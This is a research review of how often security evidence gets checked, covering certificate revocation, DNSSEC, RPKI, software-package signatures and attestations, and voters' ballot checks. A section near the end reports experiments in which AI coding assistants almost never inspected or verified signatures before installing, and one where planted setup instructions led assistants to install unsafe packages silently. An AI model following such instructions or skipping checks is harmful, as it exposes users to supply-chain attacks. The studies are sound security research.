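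Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, built CRLite to compress this information. CRLite uses filters, data structures that can check whether an item is on a list without storing the list. A filter flags every item on the list, but also a few that are not. For certificates, those false alarms would block websites whose certificates have not been revoked. Mozilla can remove the false alarms in advance because public transparency logs give it a list of the certificates in use. It runs all those certificates through the filter, identifies the false alarms, and adds a second filter to correct them.

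Suppose authorities have revoked 10,000 of 1,000,000 certificates. A first filter might flag all 10,000, along with 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900 false alarms. In theory, this takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, per revoked certificate, for a total of 66,000 bits. A second filter needs about one bit for each of the 19,900 flagged certificates to record whether it is really revoked. Together, the filters take about 86,000 bits, or 11 kB. A plain list of 10,000 serial numbers of 16 bytes each would take 160 kB.

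Firefox downloads about 300 kB a day on average. Roughly 90 kB of that comes from a fresh 4 MB copy every 45 days, and the rest comes from updates in between. The table uses Mozilla's figures.

| Source of revocation data | Size of a daily download | Share of revocations covered |
|---|---|---|
| All the authorities' lists | 300 MB | All |
| Chrome's selected list | 600 kB | About 1% |
| Firefox's CRLite | 300 kB | All that appear in the logs |

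Mozilla enabled CRLite, a more complete revocation check than OCSP, for all desktop users from Firefox 137, in 2025. As the share of revocation checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla did not run a controlled experiment, but the improvement makes sense because OCSP requests had been delaying connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

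Google sends Chrome users a list of about 35,000 revocations it considers important, out of some four million. In 2015, Liu and colleagues found that the list covered 0.35% of revocations. A tester who chose a revoked certificate at random would therefore expect the list to omit it about 99 times in 100.

Whether that matters depends on how well Google chooses which revocations to list. If most revocations are administrative, a short list of stolen keys could provide much of the benefit. Mozilla replies that nobody can reliably tell which revocations are dangerous to ignore, because about half come without a stated reason. Mozilla is defending its own product, but the missing reasons do make it hard to choose. There is little evidence of harm to settle the dispute, and Ristić remarks that we rarely hear of attacks using stolen keys and certificates.

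Other software has made less progress than browsers. Ochtman writes in *Upki* that Linux programs outside the browser do not check revocation when they connect to websites, while Windows and macOS have system services for it. Ochtman presents a project that aims to bring CRLite's data to these programs. *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) announces an early version for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

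### Signed domain names

Before a browser can connect to a website, it needs the site's numerical address. It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider or a company such as Google, and the resolver looks up the address. DNSSEC is a system for signing these address records so that resolvers can detect forgeries. A resolver that validates the signatures returns an error if one is wrong.

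APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) describes a planted-fault test that covers much of the world's internet population. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, buys 15 to 20 million online advertisements a day. A script in each advertisement makes the user's browser fetch something from two new domain names, one with a correct signature and one with a deliberately wrong one. APNIC runs the only servers that can answer for these names, so its records show which fetches succeeded.

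APNIC counts a user as protected if the resolver requests the signing keys for both names and the browser fetches only the correctly signed one, which serves as the control. Each test uses fresh names so that no resolver can reuse an earlier answer. APNIC then weights the results by the number of internet users in each country.

Many computers use more than one resolver. If the first one rejects the bad signature, the computer generally tries the next, and if that one doesn't validate, the user reaches the mis-signed name even though the first check worked. APNIC puts these users in a separate category, "partial" validation.

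Huston (2025) stresses in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* that the test counts users behind validating resolvers, not resolvers or signed names. It also covers ordinary people who don't know a test is under way. It can therefore support estimates for whole countries, which a test of 40 hand-picked devices cannot.

CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) cites figures for 2025 from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen. About 36% of user lookups went through a validating resolver, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures. DNSSEC is a counterexample to the idea that people produce evidence and nobody verifies it, since checking is much more common than signing.

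The likely reason is that one decision by a large resolver protects millions of users, who don't have to do anything. Signing requires each domain's owner to manage two kinds of key, replace them periodically, and coordinate some of the replacements with the company that registered the domain. A mistake can make the website unreachable for everyone whose resolver validates. Technical skill alone evidently doesn't determine who signs. In a survey of 905 domains reported in the same CircleID article, about 34% of government domains outside the United States used DNSSEC, compared with 20% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 3% of sports brands' domains.

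A lookup is protected only if the owner has signed the domain and the resolver validates the signature. If both were spread evenly, about 0.36 × 0.07, or 2.5%, of lookups would be protected. That share would rise to 7% if every resolver validated, or to 36% if every owner signed. These figures are rough because people visit some domains far more than others.

A resolver's check also leaves a gap between the resolver and the user's device, which generally accepts the resolver's answer without checking the signature itself. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver. In September 2026, about 10% of the queries Cloudflare received were for signed domains, about 10% came from clients that asked for the signature data, and only 0.54% counted as validated from end to end. This last figure is much lower than the 36% because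 it requires both a signed domain and a client that asks for the data.

### Signed internet routes

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which announce to each other the blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. The protocol they use doesn't check these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and draw in traffic meant for those addresses.

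The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of IP addresses publish a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then classify an announcement as valid if it matches an authorisation, invalid if it conflicts with the authorisations for that block, or "not found" if the block has no authorisation. Networks generally accept routes classified as "not found".

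In internet routing, signing is ahead of checking. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of routes for IPv4, the older and more common kind of internet address, were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid. Only 26.6% of APNIC's measuring points supported validation, and in the Asia-Pacific region only 13.2% did. These percentages count different things, routes and measuring points, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real lag.

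Signing has continued to spread since then. By July, 65.6% of IPv4 address blocks had an authorisation, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. Part of the growth came from China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with an authorisation rose from 4% to 81% in a few months of 2026, after the national registry began publishing authorisations in bulk. No single body can switch on checking in the same way, because each network sets its own policy.

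The burdens are also distributed differently than in DNSSEC. APNIC explains that network operators see publishing an authorisation as low-risk and well supported by tools. But rejecting invalid routes can cut off legitimate traffic, because many invalid announcements come from configuration errors. Kentik describes how a signed but faulty authorisation for North Korea's four address blocks caused a national outage when networks rejected the routes, as they were supposed to.

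Counting the networks that validate routes probably understates the protection they provide. Large networks that carry traffic for others pass on only the routes they accept, so when one drops an invalid route, its customers may never receive it. This is similar to the case in which a few checkers protect everyone else. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet.

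Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, measured where traffic goes when a route announcement is invalid. Between April and July 2026, they sent 169.5 million probes from 1,811 networks towards address blocks with invalid announcements that they found on the live internet. They studied only IPv6, the newer kind of address. When the invalid route was the only one, about a quarter of the probes headed for the network that had announced it. When an acceptable route also existed, fewer than 10% went only towards the invalid one. These are rough estimates for the internet as a whole, because more than half of the available starting points were in China and 95% of the probes in the main round had gaps in their recorded paths.

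A network that rejects invalid routes can still have its traffic misdirected by another network that accepts them. Suppose network A rejects an invalid route for a small block of addresses and instead uses a valid route for a larger block that contains it. If that valid route passes through network B, which has accepted the invalid one, B sends the traffic to the wrong place because routers prefer the most specific route they know. Tian and colleagues report a case of this collateral damage, which an operator can't detect from its own routing tables alone.

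Networks that validate RPKI records may also get different results for the same record. Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, fed deliberately altered records to the three most popular validation programs and compared the results. They found 61 inconsistencies and traced 23 of them to flaws in the technical standards, such as vague or conflicting requirements. One of the flaws had already left about 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks without validation. In these cases, the outcome depends on which program a network uses as well as whether it checks.

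## Registry and download records of software signatures

Programmers get much of their code from registries, websites where developers upload packages of reusable software for others to download. npm serves JavaScript, PyPI serves Python, and Docker Hub serves container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A registry's operator can count how many packages are signed, but counting how many people check the signatures is much harder because the check usually happens on the user's computer. At best, the operator can see that someone downloaded a signature file.

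### Docker Content Trust

Docker was unusually well placed to track how often users checked signatures because its signature feature, Docker Content Trust, depended on a separate server. The feature, introduced in 2015 and off by default, let publishers sign images and let users refuse any image without a valid signature. Docker (2026) explains that ordinary downloads never contacted that server, and that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub relied on the feature.

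That figure counts downloads, not people, and an automated build system can download the same image thousands of times. It also leaves out users who checked signatures with newer tools such as Cosign, or who requested an image by its digest, which fixes the content but doesn't show who published it. The figure is a good measure of how rarely people used this check, but the share of Docker images that someone checked in some way must be higher.

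Downloads of Docker's official images were due to start failing in August 2025 for the few people who did use the feature. Docker (2025) warned that the images' signing certificates would begin to expire on 8 August and that users' software did not refresh its stored copies. Downloads would continue as normal for anyone who had not turned on the signature check. Docker suggested turning it off as a workaround.

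Docker scheduled the final shutdown of the service for 8 December 2026. It also planned several four-hour outages in July and August to expose any automated systems that still depended on it. These outages work a little like planted-fault tests, because a system that checks signatures and fails closed will stop, and its owner will probably notice, while a system that never checks will keep running.

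### PGP signatures on PyPI

For years, PyPI let developers upload signatures made with PGP, an older system in which people create and manage their own long-lasting keys. Stufft's *Removing PGP from PyPI* reports a May 2023 audit, which found that developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures using 1,069 different keys over the previous three years. About 30% of the keys could not be found on the major public key servers. Nearly half of the rest were also unusable because they had no valid link to an identity or the link had expired.

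The remaining 36% of the keys, about 385, allowed what Stufft calls meaningful verification, which requires a valid signature, an unexpired key, and identity information that helps the verifier judge whether it is the right key. With any of the other keys, a stranger who downloaded a package and its signature generally could not complete the check, though someone who had obtained the key directly from the developer might have. The percentages describe keys, not signatures, so a few developers with good keys could have produced a large share of the 50,000 signatures.

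The audit is therefore strong evidence that checking was often impossible, but weaker evidence about whether anyone tried. If many users had been checking, they would have kept finding missing and expired keys, and their complaints would probably have led developers to fix the keys or stop signing. But a user who can't find a key may give up without telling anyone, and the audit has no record of users' attempts.

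Earlier testimony supports this. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes Stufft, a PyPI administrator, who knew of only one tool that checked PyPI's signatures. It belonged to Debian, a version of Linux whose volunteers repackage software from elsewhere. The volunteers had to enter each developer's key by hand. Stufft said that when a check failed, it was not unusual for them to turn off checking for that project or accept the new key without verifying it. Warsaw liked the tool but found it hard to trace other developers' authoritative keys.

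PyPI also had no record of some signature checks. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a forum discussion among Python developers, one participant explains that OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, had moved its signatures to a separate website because PyPI's administrators kept talking about dropping support. People who package OpenStack for Linux know where to find the signatures and use them to check what they download from PyPI. One packager's check can protect everyone who installs the packaged version, but PyPI's records would show the files as unsigned.

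### How many signatures are sound

Broken signatures are common in other registries too. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared how common signatures were, and what share of them were sound, in PyPI, Docker Hub, Maven Central (the main registry for Java) and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models).

| Registry | Approach to signing | What developers sign | Share of signatures that were sound |
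|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Requires it | Packages | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Played it down | Packages | 50.2% |
| Docker Hub | Offers a dedicated tool | Container images | 100% |
| Hugging Face | Takes no position | Changes to a model's files | 20.2% |

PyPI's 50.2% differs from Stufft's 36% partly because it counts signatures, while Stufft counted keys.

Nearly every package on Maven was signed because Maven required it, but almost a third of the signatures were unsound. Some keys had expired or been revoked by their owners, and others could not be found. When a key is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the developer never created it, never published it, or put it somewhere obscure. Requiring developers to sign packages can therefore achieve almost full compliance without ensuring that the signatures are usable.

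Docker Hub had the best signatures of the four registries, yet hardly any downloads used them. Its dedicated tool made signing reliable, but users still had to turn on signature checking.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for events that changed how often developers signed. A registry's policy had a large effect, but they detected no effect from news of attacks or new security standards. Developers who had signed a package once tended to keep signing it. The conclusions about causes are less certain than the counts, because the researchers could not assign policies to registries at random and the four registries differ in other ways. Still, the contrast between Maven, where nearly everyone signed, and PyPI, where hardly anyone did, is too large to dismiss easily.

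### Signatures on AI models

Hugging Face had the lowest share of sound signatures. Developers there sign commits, which are individual changes to a model's files. A model's history can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a valid signature on the latest commit does not cover the rest of the model.

A signed commit may not identify a person either. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.9 billion commits from public code projects and found signatures on 17.59% of them. But when someone edits a file through GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, and the person may have done nothing except press a button. Half of all authors had only signatures from a platform, and 0.74% had signed with a personal key. Mockus studied software in general, not AI models, but the same problem could affect any count of signed commits.

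Some software that handles AI models now uses newer kinds of signature. ONNX, a project that maintains a common file format for models, publishes signed attestations for its Python package and gives users a command to check them. A successful check shows that the package came from the project's own build system and that nobody has altered it since. The check does not cover models stored in the format, which need their own signatures.

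### Attestations on PyPI and npm

PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023 and introduced attestations in 2024. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), written by the security company that worked on the new system with PyPI, explains how it avoids the problem of lost and expired keys:

1. A project tells PyPI which automated build process may publish its packages. PyPI calls this arrangement trusted publishing.
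2. When the process runs, its host, such as GitHub, vouches for its identity. Sigstore, a free public signing service, then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key.
3. The build process uses the key to sign a statement containing the package's name and digest.
4. PyPI checks the attestation against the publisher that the project registered, and makes it available alongside the package.

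The official publishing process for GitHub includes attestations by default, so many developers did not have to change anything. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. By comparison, about 0.3% of uploads in 2023 had PGP signatures.

PyPI now verifies attestations, which should catch many of the faults that went unnoticed in PGP signatures. But users who rely on its check have to trust PyPI to report the result honestly. PyPI also accepts packages with no attestation. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of litellm, a Python package, directly to PyPI instead of going through the project's normal release process. As the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out, the files still had valid hashes, because a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed.

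Users could protect themselves by checking attestations when they install a package, but Trail of Bits described this step as "notably missing" in 2024. *PEP 740*, the standard for PyPI's attestations, makes no recommendation about whether installers should check them. Trail of Bits was working on a way to add the check to pip, Python's standard installer. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, that add-on had not appeared as of May 2026, and neither pip nor uv, a popular alternative, checked attestations before installing. Go's tools, by contrast, check downloads against a public log by default.

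A Python user who wants to check a package's attestation has to run a separate program. PyPI's *Consuming attestations* gives the command, which requires the user to name the code repository the package should have come from. The user has to know this reference value already.

A Python lock file lists the exact packages that a project uses, and the new format can also record who published each one. In *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* on snarky.ca, Brett Cannon, who proposed the format, suggests that users write a short program to compare this record with what PyPI reports. Failing that, they can watch for publisher details that disappear when someone updates the lock file. Both methods depend on users choosing to check.

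npm also leaves the check to a separate command. The registry signs every package itself, which protects users if someone tampers with a package on a mirror or proxy, as npm explains. This signature does not show that the developer published the package. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells users to install their packages first and then run the command "npm audit signatures". In the example given there, the command checks 1,640 packages in two seconds. It also verifies any provenance attestations, according to the manual page distributed by Debian.

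By the time the command runs after installation, a malicious package may already have run its own setup script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running such scripts unless the user allows them, with release planned for July 2026. This change removes one opportunity for an attacker, whether a person or an AI assistant installs the package, but it doesn't establish who published the package.

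### What makes checking difficult

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security specialists from 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. The specialists described technical, organisational and human obstacles that have slowed the use of signatures, and they disagreed about how much signing matters. Even major attacks and new regulations appeared to have little effect on whether their organisations adopted signing.

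Eighteen interviews can't show how common any of these views is. The researchers recruited through the organising committee of a software conference, their industry contacts, and recommendations from participants. All the participants worked on security teams or for companies with security products, so they were probably more interested in signatures than most people who install software. Even they disagreed about the value of signing.

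The tools are another obstacle. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 public discussions of problems with Sigstore and four other sets of signing tools. Complaints about command-line programs, policy settings and verification were especially common. The newer tools spare developers from managing keys, but somebody still has to decide which identities to accept. People who never tried to verify anything would not have complained, so these discussions can show where verification is difficult but not how many people avoid it.

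*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how easily a reasonable policy can go wrong. A Sigstore certificate for a package usually names the code repository, the build process, and the branch or tag used for the release. A tag often contains the version number, so it changes with every release. In the study, a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of this identity changes flagged 125 of the 165 packages that had at least two such signatures (75.8%). When the rule ignored the branch or tag, it flagged 23 (13.9%).

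Ignoring the branch removes useful information, because some projects release from a separate branch for each older version they maintain. Santos-Grueiro recommends accepting any tag but still checking the branch for those projects.

### A package manager that enforces a rule

Santos-Grueiro's main subject is pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered an optional rule called "no-downgrade" to detect signs that someone has bypassed a project's usual release process. The rule ranks a release by a trusted publisher highest, one with a provenance attestation next, and one with neither lowest. Under this rule, pnpm does not install a version if any version of the same package published earlier ranks higher. It ignores test versions when checking a stable release.

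On 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro turned on the rule and tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 of the most popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. pnpm blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). The problem was usually in a dependency rather than the package itself.

Legitimate backports caused more than half of the 92 failures. A backport is a fix that developers copy from the current version of their software to an older version that people still use. The most troublesome one was version 6.3.1 of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its developers released version 7.5.2, which fixed a security flaw and had a provenance attestation. In July, one of them copied the fix to version 6 and published it by hand, without an attestation. pnpm therefore treats the fix as a "possible package takeover".

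That one release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages, so the 1.6% figure depends heavily on it. Taking this into account, Santos-Grueiro gives 95% intervals of 0% to 4.5% for the popular packages and 4.1% to 11.7% for the recently updated ones.

Many users responded by making exceptions. Of 4,516 public projects that had turned on the rule, 37.1% exempted at least one release, and 994 exempted semver 6.3.1. Exempting one version that somebody has reviewed does little harm. But 290 projects exempted entire packages, which also lets through any future attack on those packages.

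In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. One of them, 0.30.4, followed the developers' own 0.30.3. Neither 0.30.3 nor 0.30.4 had an attestation, and both came from the same account, so pnpm blocks both for the same reason. A user who exempted every version of axios to install the real 0.30.3 would also have allowed the malicious 0.30.4.

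### How many attacks the rule could catch

The rule can catch an attack only if an earlier release of the package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 (17.5%) had a trusted publisher or provenance before the attack. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because attackers often hit many packages in one campaign. Two campaigns accounted for about half of the 289.

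The rule did not always help, even where earlier evidence existed. It flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions in the advisories. It flagged none of the 119 others that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, as in the TanStack attack.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen passwords or access tokens, involving 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers could have evaded it for 15 of them. For 13 of the 15, they could have built the package in their own repository and attached genuine provenance from there, because pnpm checks only whether a package has provenance, not whether the provenance comes from the right repository. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a different trusted publisher. The rule caught the 17 releases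 partly because few people used the check, so attackers had no reason to prepare for it.

Both numbers should rise as more projects adopt attestations. Among npm packages that release regularly, about 51% of popular ones and 26% of randomly chosen ones now have provenance. Wider adoption gives the rule more earlier releases to compare with, but also more chances to block a legitimate release that somebody published by hand.

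### Fewer false blocks and other defences

Comparing each release only with others in the same major version would reduce false blocks, preventing up to 59 of the 92 failed installations and allowing the semver fix. But it would also let through three of the 17 malicious releases that the current rule catches, including axios 0.30.4. Another option is to exempt releases older than a set cutoff. With a cutoff of one year or less, none of the popular packages failed, because all the releases responsible were more than a year old, but new backports would still cause false blocks.

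Developers can avoid the problem by publishing their backports through the usual automated process. In April 2026, the developers of uuid, another JavaScript package, fixed a security flaw in three older versions. They published one fix by hand and two through their trusted publisher, and pnpm blocked only the manual one. Five days later, they released that fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

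A waiting period performed better than the no-downgrade rule on the reconstructed attacks. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a user who refused to install anything less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41, whatever their attestations. The rule flags the remaining five, so the two together would have stopped all 41. But the waiting period works only because somebody else discovers the attack in time. If everyone waited a day, discovery would depend more on people and programs that inspect new packages without installing them for use.

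Registries can also refuse suspicious releases before users see them. npm now lets a project reject uploads made with an access token, which would have stopped the npm attackers who had stolen only a token. Such a setting would have blocked 20 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks if every package had used it. In the other 21, the attacker had taken over a developer's account and could have changed the setting. Santos-Grueiro suggests delaying such changes and recording them in a public log, so that users have time to reject releases made under the new setting.

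## Experiments on whether people and AI assistants check

Most signature checks would take place on users' own computers, so registries would have no record of them. In an experiment, researchers can supply the evidence, record what each person or program does with it, and change one condition at a time.

### AI coding assistants

Programmers now often let AI assistants install software for them. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether the assistants look at the software's signatures and other accompanying evidence. Shan, of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, deposited the full study plan eight days before the first trial, which made it hard to choose a measure afterwards to suit the results.

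In each trial, an assistant received a copy of a software project and a request to install it. Shan used a random draw and fixed screening rules to choose six real projects from a list of 87. Three were for supercomputers and three were for quantum computing. Each project came in nine versions. One was unmodified, and most of the others contained added evidence, such as a release signature or a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). In two versions, the signature or attestation was made with a key that the project's files did not list, as might happen if an attacker had forged the release.

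The main study consisted of 1,200 trials with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model that ran on Shan's own hardware, and 360 each with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Shan scored the trials from the test machine's logs, because an assistant's own account of its work can be wrong. The table shows how often an assistant opened any of the evidence before deciding whether to install.

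| Version of the project | Trials | Evidence opened first |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 384 | 0 |
| Software bill of materials | 192 | 1 |
| Valid release signature | 192 | 0 |
| Release signature from the wrong key | 192 | 1 |
| Valid build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation from the wrong key | 192 | 0 |
| Statement of the project's official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four kinds of valid evidence | 192 | 0 |
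| Project records that contradict each other | 192 | 1 |

In total, assistants opened evidence first in 9 of 1,920 trials, or 0.5%. They never ran a command to verify a signature or attestation in these trials or in 194 more with other models. The versions with the wrong key therefore do not test whether assistants can recognise a forgery, since a forged signature file looks much like a valid one until someone verifies it.

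The 0.5% rate of opening evidence before installing is an average over models that behaved very differently. Qwen, which accounts for most of the trials, took about two steps per trial and never opened any evidence. Flash-Lite opened some in two trials, but only after installing. Sonnet was the only model to open evidence before installing, which it did in nine trials, or 2.5% of its total. Weighting the three models equally would raise the overall rate to 0.8%.

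Shan's planned statistical test compared the versions with added evidence to the unmodified ones and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.50). This result adds little, because the unmodified versions had none of the added files to open. Only 960 of the 1,920 trials included a signature or attestation to verify. Zero checks in 960 independent trials would put the true rate of checking below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but Shan's trials were repeated runs on the same six projects, so the real uncertainty is greater.

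### More capable models and approval prompts

The 194 additional trials used Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, which were among the most capable models available at the time. Fable opened no evidence in its 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened none in 72, and Kimi opened some in one of its 72. Fable's trials cost about a dollar each, ten times as much as Sonnet's, and the study reached its spending limit before Fable's trials were finished. Shan concludes that paying more for a model did not get the evidence checked.

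None of these models verified anything, but the study can't show that they look at evidence less often than Sonnet does. Shan tested them only on the unmodified copies and the copies with all four kinds of evidence, and Sonnet also opened nothing in its 108 trials on those two versions. Shan's cost figures imply that only about 21 of Fable's 50 trials contained any added evidence, and zero openings in 21 trials is consistent with a true opening rate of up to about 15%.

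Many coding assistants ask the user for approval before they run a command. Assistants had to do this in half of the main trials and ran commands directly in the other half. They opened evidence first in 3 of 960 trials with approval prompts and 6 of 960 without, so having to ask evidently did not make them more careful.

A script granted all 4,498 requests, so the study did not test what happens when a person reads a request and refuses it. An approval prompt might still help if the user asks who signed the package, but a user who always clicks "yes" would add no more protection than the script did.

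### How far the result reaches

Shan's paper is a preprint by one author, and nobody appears to have repeated the study yet. An earlier pilot by Shan had a similar result. None of its 60 records of assistants' decisions contained a reference to a project's statement of its official channels, although six of the ten projects had published one.

The test machines had no network connection, so the assistants could not look up a signature in a public transparency log, as an assistant on a programmer's computer could. Most installation commands also failed because the machines could not download other packages that the projects needed. That matters less, since Shan measured what the assistants did before they installed.

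All nine openings came from two of the six projects, at least seven of them from faasm. Unlike the other projects, faasm has no standard Python packaging files, so an assistant may have to look around more to work out how to install it. Some of the openings could have come from that search rather than from concern about security.

The value of a check is also debatable, because the user had supplied the software and the verification keys were in the same folder, where anyone who had tampered with the software could have replaced them too. A human programmer might also have skipped the check, and the study had no human comparison group. The study measured what assistants do by default when someone simply asks them to install a program.

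### When someone tells the assistant to check

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Bagmar and Saraf gave coding assistants setup instructions that led to unsafe packages. The instructions contained clues, such as a misspelled name or an unfamiliar download site. Models that installed an unsafe package without comment recognised the attack when the researchers asked about it. Adding a short security instruction and a program that checked names, sources and versions before each installation closed most of the gap between what the models caught unprompted and what they recognised when asked.

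Those attacks left clues that a model could often spot by reading, but to verify a signature, an assistant has to run the right command with the right key and act on the result. Shan did not test assistants instructed to do this, so how well they would do is unclear.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that signatures suit AI agents, which could enforce an automatic check before they use any component. Shan's trials suggest that agents will not do this unless asked. The check would probably be more reliable in the harness, the ordinary program that passes the model's commands to the computer. A harness can refuse to install a package until a check has passed, much as PyPI refuses an upload whose attestation doesn't match the registered publisher. Shan suggests that laboratories buying an assistant ask whether its harness verifies signatures and attestations before installation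 and logs the result.

### Voters checking their printed ballots

Security researchers have studied how people check in much more detail, particularly in voting. In parts of the United States, voters make their choices on a touch screen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which a scanner counts. Officials can later audit the paper ballots to check the scanner's count. But if the machine printed the wrong candidate, the audit would confirm the wrong vote, because only the voter knows what they chose.

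In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) tested this safeguard by planting faults. They set up a mock polling station in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines they had modified to change one contest on every printed ballot. The 241 participants voted on 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, believing the study was about how easy the machines were to use.

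Of the 91 participants who received no special encouragement to check, 40% looked at their printed ballot for at least two seconds. Only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong, and 7.8% described the error in a survey afterwards. Some assumed the touch screen had already recorded their vote. When a poll worker asked one participant about checking the printout, the participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

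The researchers tried six ways of encouraging the other participants to check. In two of them, they gave participants a slate, a written list of candidates to vote for, which they could carry with them.

| Encouragement | Participants | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
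| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A slate, plus the statement about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A slate, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the early reminder did not raise the number of reports. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Speaking to voters after the ballot had printed worked better, and an average of 14% reported the error. But the groups were small, and only the combination in the last row produced a statistically significant increase.

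Telling voters that the paper was the official record made nearly all of them look at it, yet five in six still did not report the error. Looking at a ballot is only the "opened" stage. To check it, voters have to compare it with their choices, and they may not remember all of them across 13 contests. A slate gives them something to compare the ballot with. Of the 26 participants who voted exactly as their slate directed, 73% noticed the change, compared with one of the eight who departed from it.

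The size of the slate's effect may not carry over to real elections. The researchers had filled in the slate at random, and participants may have been checking whether they had followed the instructions. People who bring a list of their own favourites might check their ballots less carefully. The participants were also better educated than American voters in general.

In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) tested 108 people and concluded that most voters can verify their ballots but mostly don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum and colleagues (2022) required participants to compare their ballots with a slate, and the participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests. So the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain the low rate in the mock election.

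### How many complaints would reveal an attack

One person who tests a software package can warn everyone else who uses it, whereas a voter can check only one ballot. Complaints from many voters could still add up to evidence of an attack, and Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints officials would receive.

Suppose a candidate wins by a fraction *m* of the votes. To reverse the result, an attacker has to move *m*/2 of the votes from the winner to the other candidate. If voters catch and correct a fraction *d* of the misprinted ballots, the attacker has to misprint a larger share of the ballots, *m*/(2(1 − *d*)). The share of voters who complain is *d* times that.

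To erase a winning margin of 0.5% among 100,000 voters, an attacker needs 250 changed votes to go unnoticed. If voters catch 6.6% of the errors, the attacker has to misprint about 268 ballots, and about 18 people complain. Officials could easily blame those complaints on voters' mistakes. If voters catch 86%, the attacker has to misprint nearly 1,800 ballots, and about 1,500 people complain.

Better checking therefore helps in two ways, by producing more complaints and by forcing the attacker to cheat more. But the benefit is small at first. Raising *d* from 6.6% to 14% would produce only about 20 more complaints in this example. If officials investigated only when 0.1% of voters complained, voters would have to catch about 29% of the errors to trigger an investigation. If rerunning the election, a more drastic step, required complaints from 1% of voters, voters would have to catch 80% of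 the errors.

These figures are for an attacker who picks ballots at random. An attacker who could guess which voters were less likely to check would face fewer complaints. Voters also have to trust what they saw, and five of the participants who noticed a change thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

### Checking in real elections

Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks, who observed voters at a polling place during a real election. Half of the voters did not inspect their printed ballots, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest. The share who looked is close to the 40% in the mock election, which suggests that the artificial setting did not distort this part of the result much.

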